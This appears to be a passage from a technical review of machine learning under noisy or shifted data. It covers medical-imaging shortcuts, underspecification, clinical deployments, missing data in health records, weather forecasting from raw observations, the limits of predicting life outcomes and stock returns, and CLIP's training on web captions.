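External validation can miss a shortcut that also works at the new site. If men were more likely to test positive at both sites, a network could score higher at both by recognising the patient's sex. DeGrave and colleagues therefore recommend examining which parts of the image a network uses, as well as testing it at other sites.

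One remedy is to train the network to ignore a known shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) does this for the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and reports better results at an outside hospital than with ordinary training. The same approach does not work for the source of an X-ray when every positive comes from one source, because removing all information about the source would also remove all information about the label.

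Better data collection helps more directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes a search for two cues, sharpness and contrast, in four COVID-19 datasets. Both cues were present in COVIDx, an early open dataset from computer scientists, but absent from the three datasets curated by medical professionals. Careful collection at one institution still doesn't guarantee stable performance. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model's AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second dataset from the same institution, even though the two collection periods overlapped by more than ten months.

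*Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed COVID-19 models for chest X-rays and CT scans. Of the 2,212 papers found, 415 looked relevant and 61 documented their methods well enough for detailed review. None of the 61 described a model fit for potential clinical use.

Many papers reported excellent scores, with accuracies of 0.88 to 0.99 for common network designs on X-rays. But 29 of the 37 deep-learning papers had no external validation, and one study's "external" test set contained data also used for training. Several used children as the healthy comparison group, so a network could have learned to distinguish adults from children rather than detect disease. Almost none of these studies could have established whether their networks detected COVID-19 in images, so the review leaves open whether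 networks can do so.

### Underspecification

In Zech's combined dataset, knowing the hospital improved predictions, so training favoured the shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different failure, which neither raises nor lowers a model's score on the usual test. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

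Suppose a model scores retinal photographs by $wa + (1-w)b$, where $a$ measures damaged blood vessels and $b$ measures a colour that one camera gives to diseased eyes. If $a$ and $b$ are equal in every training picture, all values of $w$ give the same scores on those pictures. Chance details such as the random starting weights may then determine $w$. If a new camera changes $b$, a model with $w = 1$ still works, but one with $w = 0$ fails.

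D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 fifty times with different random seeds. The resulting models had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. But on heavily pixelated versions of the pictures, their accuracy averaged only 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

They did the same with a model that detects diabetic eye disease, training ten copies that differed only in the random starting point of their final training stage. The copies' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera's test set had only 287 pictures, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test indicated that its small size did not explain the difference. Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for all four familiar cameras, but the reliability of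 their probabilities clearly differed for the new camera.

A recurrent network, which reads a patient's record one time step after another, predicted kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from the records of 703,782 US veterans. Researchers trained 15 versions of the network that scored similarly on the standard test. They then shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Performance fell and varied more between versions. Even two versions that differed only in their random seed were affected very differently, and most of the decisions that changed in one were for different patients or times than those that changed in the other.

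So a hospital could validate one copy of a model, retrain it with the same code and data, and get a copy that depends more heavily on the laboratory's schedule. But a kidney model trained without any time stamps did just as well on the standard test, which suggests that developers can sometimes correct underspecification by removing an unreliable cue, without losing accuracy. To know which cue to remove, they have to understand how the hospital works.

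### Two systems in use

A model can also work poorly in a clinic for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. In *A human-centered evaluation of a deep learning system deployed in clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease at eleven clinics in Thailand. Nurses photographed patients' eyes, and the system either graded each photograph or rejected it as too poor to grade. In the first six months it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and slow internet connections delayed the results.

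Rejecting a blurred photograph is safer than guessing, but patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey. Testing only on gradable photographs does not measure this burden. The study was mainly about nurses' and patients' experience and did not measure the accuracy of the grades.

The second system, from Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

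At the alert threshold examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (12%) involved sepsis. It caught 33% of all sepsis cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in external validations at other hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

The model in this case was a penalised regression, a simple formula that adds up weighted inputs, though people sometimes cite the case as a failure of deep learning. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* adds that the weights were the same for every hospital. The case is therefore evidence that moving a model between hospitals is hard whatever the method, but it doesn't show whether a deep network would have done better.

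The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in November 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These are much better than Michigan's result for the first version, although differences in patients and the definition of sepsis make the studies hard to compare. Local training could plausibly explain the improvement. Performance still varied widely between institutions, and staff still received many alerts, most of them false.

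### Why a value is missing

Health records have gaps because doctors order tests only for some patients at some times. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Let $M$ record which values are missing, and let $X_{\text{obs}}$ and $X_{\text{mis}}$ be the observed and missing values.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | $P(M \mid X_{\text{obs}}, X_{\text{mis}}) = P(M)$ | A technician drops a blood sample |
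| Missing at random | $P(M \mid X_{\text{obs}}, X_{\text{mis}}) = P(M \mid X_{\text{obs}})$ | A clinic tests everyone over 60, and the record gives each patient's age |
| Missing not at random | $M$ depends on $X_{\text{mis}}$ even given $X_{\text{obs}}$ | A doctor tests patients who look ill, and the record does not mention how they look |

In the second case, a program can estimate the missing results from patients of the same age. In the third, the untested patients are healthier than the tested ones in ways the record does not show, so filling the gaps with typical results makes the untested patients look sicker than they are.

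Discarding patients with incomplete records introduces its own bias. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics. Those with severe, life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. A study limited to patients with plenty of data would therefore select mostly sick ones.

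The timing of a laboratory test can predict a patient's survival better than its result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, used 272 types of laboratory test to predict three-year survival among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, merely having had the test was associated with survival, after adjusting for age, sex and race. For 118 of the 174 tests where they could compare timing with results, the timing (the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the previous test) predicted survival better than the result did.

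Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. survived less often (85.4%) than patients tested at 4 p.m. whose count was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%). Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 a.m. unless they are worried about a patient, so the hour reflects a doctor's judgement that may not be in the record. Each comparison used only a single test and the patient's basic characteristics, so the advantage of timing over test results as a predictor might shrink in a model that uses the whole record.

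The same habits can mislead researchers who study biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients. Researchers first attributed it to the body clock, but part of it came from more frequent testing of the sickest patients.

### Giving a network the gaps

Replacing each gap with an average erases this information. Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, designed a recurrent network, GRU-D, that uses it. At each time step, the network receives a mask $m$ for every variable, which is 1 if someone measured it and 0 if not. The model also keeps track of the time $\delta$ since the last measurement. It replaces a missing value with a mixture of the last measurement $x_{\text{last}}$ and the overall average $\bar{x}$:

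$$\hat{x} = \gamma\,x_{\text{last}} + (1-\gamma)\,\bar{x}, \qquad \gamma = e^{-\max(0,\;w\delta + b)}.$$

The network learns $w$ and $b$ separately for each variable. Suppose a patient's last heart rate was 120, the average is 80, $w$ is 0.1 per hour and $b$ is zero. After seven hours, $\gamma$ is about 0.5 and the model uses a value of 100. After a day, $\gamma$ is 0.09 and the value is about 84. This decay matches the body's tendency to return to normal and gives old measurements less influence. The network's internal summary of the patient decays in a similar way.

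Che and colleagues tested the method on two sets of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and PhysioNet, by predicting from the first 48 hours whether patients would die in hospital. The table gives AUCs.

| Model | Receives missingness | MIMIC-III | PhysioNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | no | 0.759 | 0.742 |
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.772 | 0.763 |
| Random forest (many decision trees averaged) | no | 0.829 | 0.818 |
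| Random forest | yes | 0.829 | 0.816 |
| Recurrent network, gaps filled with averages | no | 0.819 | 0.820 |
| Recurrent network, mask and times added | yes | 0.838 | 0.816 |
| GRU-D | yes | 0.853 | 0.842 |

Information about which values were missing helped regression on both datasets but did not help random forests. Simply adding the mask and times to a recurrent network helped on only one dataset, so how a network uses this information matters too. GRU-D scored best on both datasets.

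However, a pattern of missing values can become a shortcut. It reflects how a hospital's staff work, and a new laboratory schedule can change it overnight even if the patients' health does not change. The kidney model's dependence on test times was a weakness for this reason. A warning that relies on a doctor having ordered an urgent test may also score well at every hospital yet add nothing to what doctors already suspect. Missingness is a reasonable input when a hospital trains and uses a model on its own records and checks it after every change of routine, but it is riskier in a model meant for many hospitals.

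### Deep networks against regression on health records

Rajkomar, Oren and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, gave deep networks the entire records of 216,221 adults at two US academic hospitals, including doctors' notes. The main comparison was with older risk scores that use a few variables, and the networks won easily. The supplement also included logistic regression with a much fuller set of inputs. These are its AUCs at one of the hospitals:

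| Outcome | Deep networks | Regression with fuller inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Long stay | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Most of the advantage over the old scores therefore came from using more of the record. Regression was further behind in Che's experiments, by about eight points, which suggests that its results depend heavily on how people prepare its inputs. The networks' main practical benefit was that they needed less of this preparation. All three methods were also much worse at predicting readmission than death, which may be partly due to the limited information in the record.

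Researchers have more recently trained single models, called foundation models, on many patients' histories to predict many outcomes. These models treat a history as a sequence of events and learn to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained one on data from about 400,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a British research database. The model estimates the risk of more than 1,000 diseases. They then tested it without retraining on 1.9 million people in Denmark, which has a different record system, and its predictions carried over with some loss of accuracy.

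*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger dataset, with records of 118 million patients from a database run by Epic. On 78 tasks, its model generally matched or beat models trained specifically for each task. The test patients came from the same database, so this is weaker evidence than the Danish test of how well a model works at unfamiliar hospitals. Neither study measured whether using the predictions improves patients' health.

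Missing data remain a problem for these newer models. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a transformer that estimates missing values among 39 blood measurements, then predicts complications. The paper also reports control analyses of how much of the prediction came from the pattern of testing, a check that would be useful for any model of this kind.

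### Breast-cancer screening

The strongest evidence that deep learning can work in routine care comes from breast cancer screening with mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening supported by a deep-learning system. The system estimated each woman's risk of cancer and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk.

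*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström et al., 2025) reports 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women with the AI system and 5.0 without it. The share of false alarms was almost the same, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the system.

Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. The trial therefore mainly measured how many women developed cancer between screenings, after a reassuring result. Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026 that the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with the system and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial established that the new procedure was not worse.

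MASAI used one AI system in one country. Eisemann and colleagues (2025) studied 463,094 women at twelve sites in Germany and also found that radiologists detected more cancers with AI support, 6.7 per 1,000 women against 5.7 without it. The radiologists chose when to use the system, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully correct for.

A model is more likely to succeed in screening than in the COVID-19 studies or the sepsis warnings because mammograms follow a standard procedure, biopsies confirm the cancers, and the images usually contain real evidence of the disease. Radiologists also kept the final decision. Most importantly, MASAI compared two ways of running a clinic on the women who attended it, so a shortcut that worked only in the developers' data could not have improved the result.

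## From 2020: raw measurements and weak signals

Hospital data can be noisy in two senses. The measurements have gaps and errors, and even perfect measurements would not fully determine which patients recover. The two problems are easier to tell apart in fields where one dominates. Weather forecasters work with messy measurements, but the current state of the atmosphere largely determines tomorrow's weather. Investors have precise records of past prices, which help very little in predicting next month's returns.

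### The ceiling on explained variance

For numerical outcomes, researchers often report $R^2$, the share of the variance in the outcomes that a model's predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average, and negative for a model that does worse than that. The best possible prediction for a case with inputs $X$ is the average outcome of all cases with those inputs, written $E[Y \mid X]$. Its $R^2$ is the ceiling for every model that uses the same inputs:

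$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid X])}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

The remaining variance is the irreducible error. To see how the two kinds of noise affect the ceiling, suppose that an outcome is the sum of a signal with variance $s$ and pure chance with variance $c$. A model receives $n$ measurements of the signal, each with an independent error of variance $v$. If all these quantities follow bell curves, the ceiling is

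$$R^2_{\max} = \frac{s}{s+c} \times \frac{s}{s+v/n}.$$

The first factor is the share of the outcome that the signal determines, and the second reflects how well the measurements reveal the signal. The table uses invented numbers, with measurement errors as large as the signal ($v = s$).

| Measurements | Strong signal ($s=90$, $c=10$) | Weak signal ($s=1$, $c=99$) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 45% | 0.5% |
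| Nine | 81% | 0.9% |
| Unlimited | 90% | 1% |

Enough bad measurements are nearly as good as a perfect one when the signal is strong, but no number of them gets past 1% when it is weak. Averaging also works only if the errors are independent. If every thermometer stands in the sun, the average of a thousand readings will still be too high.

### Turning observations into grids

Weather observations are irregular in space and time, and many are indirect. *GraphDOP* (2024), a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives the example of infrared instruments on satellites, which measure the radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere. That radiation depends on temperature and several other variables. Satellites also enter and leave service, so the available inputs keep changing.

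Forecasting centres handle this with data assimilation. A physical model of the atmosphere supplies a short-range forecast as a first guess, and the centre corrects it with new observations, weighting each source by its expected error. Suppose the first guess for a town is 14°C with an error variance of 1, and a thermometer reads 16°C with an error variance of 3. The best combination moves a quarter of the way towards the reading, to 14.5°C. ECMWF's method, 4D-Var, does this for the whole globe at once, using more than 20 million observations in each 12-hour cycle. The resulting grid, called an analysis, has points about 9 km apart and 137 vertical levels. The physical model fills in places where nobody took a measurement, using information from other places and earlier hours.

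A reanalysis applies one version of a data assimilation system to decades of past observations. ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5, is therefore a curated dataset like ImageNet, although most of its cleaning was done with a physics-based weather model.

In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained a deep network at Google DeepMind on 39 years of ERA5. Each weather state has 227 variables at about a million grid points, or 236 million numbers. From the current state and the one six hours earlier, GraphCast predicts the state six hours ahead. It then uses its own predictions as inputs to extend the forecast to ten days. Inside the network, information travels along a mesh covering the globe, with short links between neighbours and long ones between distant regions.

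GraphCast had a lower error than HRES, ECMWF's leading physics-based forecast, on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. GraphCast produced a forecast in under a minute on one chip, compared with about an hour for HRES. The comparison left out rain and snow because precipitation in ERA5, the reanalysis used to train GraphCast, has known biases. Any network trained on a reanalysis also learns its errors.

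Another possible weakness of the comparison is that squared error rewards vague forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit either of two towns, bringing a wind of 20 metres per second to one and none to the other. Predicting 20 for one town and 0 for the other gives an average squared error of 200, while predicting 10 for both gives only 100, even though neither town will get that wind. Networks trained on squared error therefore tend to blur their forecasts at long lead times. To check whether this explained the result, Lam and colleagues blurred both systems' forecasts by the amounts that minimised their errors. GraphCast was still better on 88.0% of the combinations.

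### Forecasting from raw observations

GraphCast replaces the physical model in the forecasting step but still needs an analysis to start from. Vaughan, Markou and colleagues removed that requirement in *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* (2024). Their system, Aardvark Weather, takes in raw observations from weather stations, ships, balloons and satellites. An encoder network turns them into a complete grid. A second network advances the grid 24 hours at a time, and a third converts the result into forecasts for individual weather stations.

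Many instruments have short records, so there are few raw observations to learn from. The team therefore first trained the encoder to reproduce ERA5 from the observations, and trained the second network on ERA5 alone. They then fine-tuned the second network on the encoder's imperfect grids, the kind of input it would get in use. Aardvark doesn't need a physical model to make a forecast, but its training relied on ERA5, which was produced with one.

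It uses about 8% of the observations available to conventional systems, but that is still a lot of data. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports that the processed archive is about 0.73 terabytes, of which stations, ships and balloons supply only about 5%.

Vaughan and colleagues compared Aardvark's errors in 2018 with those of HRES and of GFS, the main American global forecast.

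| Variable | Compared with GFS | Compared with HRES |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature at 2 m | lower at all lead times | close at long lead times |
| Wind at 10 m | similar to day 4, lower from day 5 | lower from day 7 |
| Temperature at about 1.5 km | lower at all lead times | lower from day 8 |
| Humidity at about 3 km | similar to day 1, lower from day 2 | lower from day 5 |
| Height of the 500 hPa pressure level | higher to day 8 | higher to day 8 |

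These results are impressive for so few observations, but the comparison favours Aardvark in two ways. The errors are all measured against ERA5, which Aardvark had learned to reproduce, whereas HRES differs from ERA5 even before its forecast begins. Aardvark also blurs its forecasts at long lead times, where most of its wins over HRES occur.

The station forecasts are harder to assess. Vaughan and colleagues reported errors comparable to or lower than those of a statistically corrected HRES. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* could not reproduce the published station scores with the released weights, which covered only one lead time for the fully fine-tuned system.

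ECMWF's GraphDOP goes further and learns from observations instead of a reanalysis. It receives 12 hours of observations and predicts those of the next 12 hours. The network links each observation to the nearest point on an internal mesh with points about one degree apart, advances the mesh in time, and then predicts what any instrument would measure at any place. It learns how the radiation measured by satellites relates to temperature from how the two vary together. To prevent overfitting, the developers randomly dropped a quarter of the satellite observations and half of the others during training. They used the ERA5 reanalysis only to discard gross errors in some of the conventional observations.

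In *AI-DOP*, Boucher, Alexe and colleagues compared a later version of GraphDOP with IFS, ECMWF's physics-based system, at the same resolution, using observations from the northern hemisphere outside the tropics in June 2022. For temperature at 2 metres, GraphDOP's error started at 1.8°C, compared with 2.4°C for IFS, and the two were equal by day 4. GraphDOP was more accurate for surface winds up to day 10. Higher in the atmosphere, the two were about equal for the first 24 to 36 hours, after which IFS was more accurate. The test covered only one summer month, and GraphDOP's errors were higher in winter, which the team attributes partly to a lack of snow observations.

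Raw observations are therefore usable, but in 2026 ECMWF's operational forecasts still depended on data assimilation. Its physics-based model, IFS, and its neural network, AIFS, which has been in operation since 2025, both start from 4D-Var analyses. In *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (April 2026), Boucher, Alexe and colleagues still described a purely observation-based system as an ambition. ECMWF was also still improving the physical model, and its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) announced an upgrade for May.

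### Solar power with imperfect forecasts

Some models, such as those that predict the output of solar plants, take weather forecasts as input. Developers often test these models with the weather that actually occurred, which assumes a perfect forecast. Chen, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting*, measured the effect of this assumption. They simulated solar plants at 100 sites in five US climate zones and had six types of model predict the next 24 hours of power from the previous 72 hours of data and a weather forecast. They then added errors to the forecast based on those of a real American weather model, so the errors were larger under cloud and tended to persist from one hour to the next.

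With perfect forecasts, the best model was LightGBM, a version of gradient-boosted trees, with a typical error below 3% of average power in four of the five zones. As forecast errors grew, two neural networks that process whole sequences, GRU and PatchTST, overtook it. When errors in successive hours were independent, PatchTST overtook LightGBM in the humid subtropical zone once the typical error in forecast sunlight reached about 6% of clear-sky sunlight. Persistent errors raised this threshold. With a correlation of 0.7 between successive hours, GRU overtook LightGBM in the High Plains only when errors reached about 19%.

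Averaging probably explains this pattern. If the errors are independent, the average of three neighbouring hours has a third of the error variance of a single hour, but if successive errors have a correlation of 0.7, it has three quarters. The neural networks received the whole 24-hour forecast and could combine neighbouring hours. LightGBM received only the forecast for the hour in question and summaries of past power, and persistence hardly affected its error.

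Some of the networks' advantage may therefore come from their inputs, which included neighbouring hours that a developer could also give LightGBM as extra columns. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they compared typical uses of each method, which represent the same information differently. The best model still depended on input quality, and testing with perfect forecasts would have led to the wrong choice for several zones.

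### The Fragile Families Challenge

Human lives are harder to predict than the power of a simulated solar plant given perfect weather inputs. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested how well machine learning could predict life outcomes from a social survey that had followed 4,242 American families since a child's birth. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 variables, collected up to the child's ninth year, and the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and asked them to predict the outcomes for the rest.

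In total, 160 teams built models to predict six outcomes. The best predictions reached an $R^2$ of about 0.2 for the child's school grades and the family's material hardship. For the other four (the child's persistence, eviction, a parent's layoff and a parent's job training), the best $R^2$ was about 0.05. An $R^2$ of 0.05 reduces the typical error by only 2.5% compared with predicting the average for everyone.

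The organisers used a regression with four variables as a benchmark. Three described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the same outcome, or something close to it, at age nine. The best of the 160 teams did only slightly better than this regression.

Salganik and colleagues also found that errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique. This pattern is partly a consequence of the low scores. If every model predicts something close to the average, they will all be badly wrong about a child with exceptional grades and nearly right about a child with ordinary ones. The pattern therefore does not explain the low scores or show that some families lead unpredictable lives.

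### Predicting stock returns

Returns have an even weaker signal, as one would expect. If investors could easily tell that a share would rise next month, they would buy it now, which would raise the price and remove the opportunity.

In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), Gu, Kelly and Xiu compared methods for predicting the monthly returns of nearly 30,000 US stocks over 60 years. A neural network with three hidden layers did best, reaching an $R^2$ of 0.40% on later data. Gradient-boosted trees reached 0.34%. A plain regression with all the predictors scored −3.46%, because it fitted chance patterns in the training data. Networks with four or five layers did slightly worse than the one with three, although extra depth helps with photographs. An $R^2$ of 0.40% can still be valuable to an investor, who can spread a small advantage over thousands of stocks.

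Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that models should be much larger. They reported that models with more parameters than observations predict the US stock market better than simple ones, and gave a proof that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are. They started from 15 variables, such as the ratio of dividends to prices, and turned them into as many as 12,000 features, each the sine or cosine of a random mixture of the variables. In the most striking case, they trained on only 12 monthly returns. Infinitely many settings of 12,000 weights fit 12 returns perfectly, and the method chooses the one with the smallest weights.

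Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what such a model does. Its forecast is a weighted average of the 12 past returns, and the weights depend on how similar the variables were in each past month to their current values. If $d$ is the distance between the two sets of values, the similarity is close to

$$k = e^{-2d^2}.$$

The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.14 at a distance of 1. The variables change slowly, so the latest months are nearly always the most similar and get the largest weights. The model therefore takes positions that profit if recent returns continue, a strategy investors call momentum. When the variables fluctuate more, all the distances grow, the weights shrink and the model takes smaller positions. Momentum happened to be profitable in the historical data, but the model would have followed it whatever the training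 returns were.

Nagel confirmed this with two tests. In the first, he altered the returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. The model still followed a momentum strategy and lost money. In the second, he replaced the 15 variables with artificial ones that changed just as slowly but lacked most of the originals' predictive content. The strategy's performance hardly changed. A model that had learned to use the economic variables should have adapted in the first test and failed in the second.

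Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*. As they added features, the model's error on new data peaked when the number of features equalled the number of training months, and then fell. But it never fell below the error of a forecast that ignores all the variables and predicts the average past return. They proved that this happens when there is no signal, although the fall can look like evidence that larger models find more signal. With no signal, the best penalty on large weights is infinite, which reduces the model to the average.

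Their analysis also shows why counting parameters can mislead. The effective number of parameters is

$$1 + \sum_j \frac{d_j^2}{d_j^2 + z},$$

where $z$ is the penalty and $d_j^2$ measures how much the features vary in direction $j$. A model with 1,000 features and a penalty of a billion has an effective size of about 1, while an unpenalised model with 15 features has an effective size of 16. The nominally larger model is the simpler of the two.

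Malamud and Kelly (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that these criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or results. They also distinguish nominal from effective complexity. Nagel's tests are strong evidence that the model trained on 12 months of data did not find a signal, though the theory may well hold where a signal exists and there is enough data to find it.

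### Small samples or an unpredictable world

A low score does not prove that the ceiling is low. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, make this objection precise. A model with many parameters fits some of the noise in its training data, which adds to its error on new data. They showed how to calculate the size of this effect, $L$, as a multiple of the noise variance, from the predictors alone. For large samples, this gives a lower bound on the ceiling:

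$$R^2_{\max} \ge \frac{R^2 + L}{1 + L}.$$

Suppose the outcomes have a variance of 1 and $L$ is 0.5. If nothing were predictable, the model's squared error would be about 1.5. If the measured error is only 1.1, the noise variance can be at most 1.1/1.5, or 0.73, so at least 27% of the variance is predictable, even though the model's $R^2$ is −0.10. Using this method, the three economists estimate that at least 20% of the variance in market returns is predictable in principle, although the best models predict only 1% to 2% of the variance in monthly returns.

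That figure is uncertain because the derivation assumes that the noise always has the same variance, while real markets alternate between calm and turbulent periods. Suppose returns are completely unpredictable, with a variance of 0.5 in the training months and 1 in the test months. The fitted noise then adds only 0.25 to the error, and the formula wrongly implies that at least 17% is predictable. Such mismatches may partly cancel over many training periods, but the proof does not cover them. In its one clear success, the method implied that 10% of the variance in unexpected changes in the US Treasury bill rate was predictable, and a more flexible model then achieved an $R^2$ of 10%.

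Even if stock returns contain a predictable signal, more data may not reveal it. The market produces only 12 monthly returns a year, and returns from the 1930s may follow different patterns from today's. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (2025) divides a model's error by source: an unsuitable type of model, too little data, and changes over time. A longer training period reduces the error from too little data but can increase the error from changes over time.

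The objection is more promising for life outcomes, because governments hold records on whole populations. The Fragile Families teams had about six times as many variables as families with known outcomes, so they could easily have missed real patterns. In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* (2023), Savcisens and colleagues used Danish registers covering about six million people. They turned each life into a sequence of dated events, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a change of address, and trained a transformer called life2vec on them. It was better than life tables and simpler networks at predicting which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years.

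This shows that detailed records and large samples can improve predictions, but not that the Fragile Families outcomes are predictable. Health registers record many causes of death directly, but no register records a teenager's motivation. The Danish test of a disease model in the previous section has the same limitation. A fairer test would be to predict school grades or evictions from registers and measure how the score changes with the number of people in the training data. If the score keeps rising, the sample was too small. If it levels off far below 1, a larger sample would not help, because either the registers lack the important facts or the outcome depends largely on chance.

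Interviews can help separate those last two explanations. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* draws on interviews with 40 families from the original survey. It traces some of the unpredictability to circumstances that the survey missed or measured badly, which a better survey could partly correct. It traces some to events after the last survey, and no data collected at age nine could have included those.

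## From 2021: training on large, unfiltered web data

Photographs and speech have a strong signal, so many imperfect examples can be nearly as useful as clean ones. The web has hundreds of millions of captioned pictures and hundreds of thousands of hours of transcribed audio, most of it far messier than ImageNet. From 2021, networks trained on such data performed better on unfamiliar inputs than networks trained on curated data.

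### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP, an image network that OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and the text that appeared with them on the web. OpenAI's announcement post, *CLIP*, describes this data as "unfiltered, highly varied, and highly noisy". Nobody sorted the pictures into classes. During training, CLIP had to pick out which of 32,768 texts belonged to a given picture.

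One part of the network turns each picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and another part does the same for each text. For picture $i$ in a batch of $N$ pairs, the loss is

$$\ell_i = -\ln \frac{e^{\cos(u_i,\,v_i)/\gamma}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(u_i,\,v_j)/\gamma}}.$$

Here $u_i$ is the vector of picture $i$ and $v_j$ is the vector of text $j$. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The network also learns the number $\gamma$. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.1 and there are three texts, where the right one has a cosine of 0.3 and the other two have 0.1. The fraction is then 0.79 and the loss is 0.24. If all three texts matched equally well, the fraction would be 1/3 and the loss 1.10. A second loss of the same form matches each text to its picture. Researchers call this a contrastive objective because it contrasts the true pair with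 false ones.

A caption can therefore be useful without describing the picture properly, as long as it fits the picture better than the captions of random other pictures do. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) includes a photograph of a rocking chair with the title "SILENT ROCKER" and a note that Mose's mother has left the building. The mention of Mose's mother has little effect on training because she appears in few other captions, but words for rocking chairs keep appearing with pictures of them. Captions that are wrong at random partly cancel out, as random label errors do, but recurring errors do not. If most captions that mention huskies come with pictures of snow, the network can learn to connect the word "husky" with snow.

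CLIP can classify a picture by comparing its vector with those of texts written for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The predicted class is the one whose text vector is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the network needs no labelled examples of the task.

### Equal on ImageNet, far apart elsewhere

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduces CLIP and compares it with ResNet-101, a conventional network trained on ImageNet's labels. The two have the same accuracy on ImageNet, although CLIP was trained without those labels.

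| Test set | Pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | original test pictures | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | repetition of ImageNet's collection | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | art and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | household objects in unusual positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | black-and-white sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 2.7% | 77.1% |

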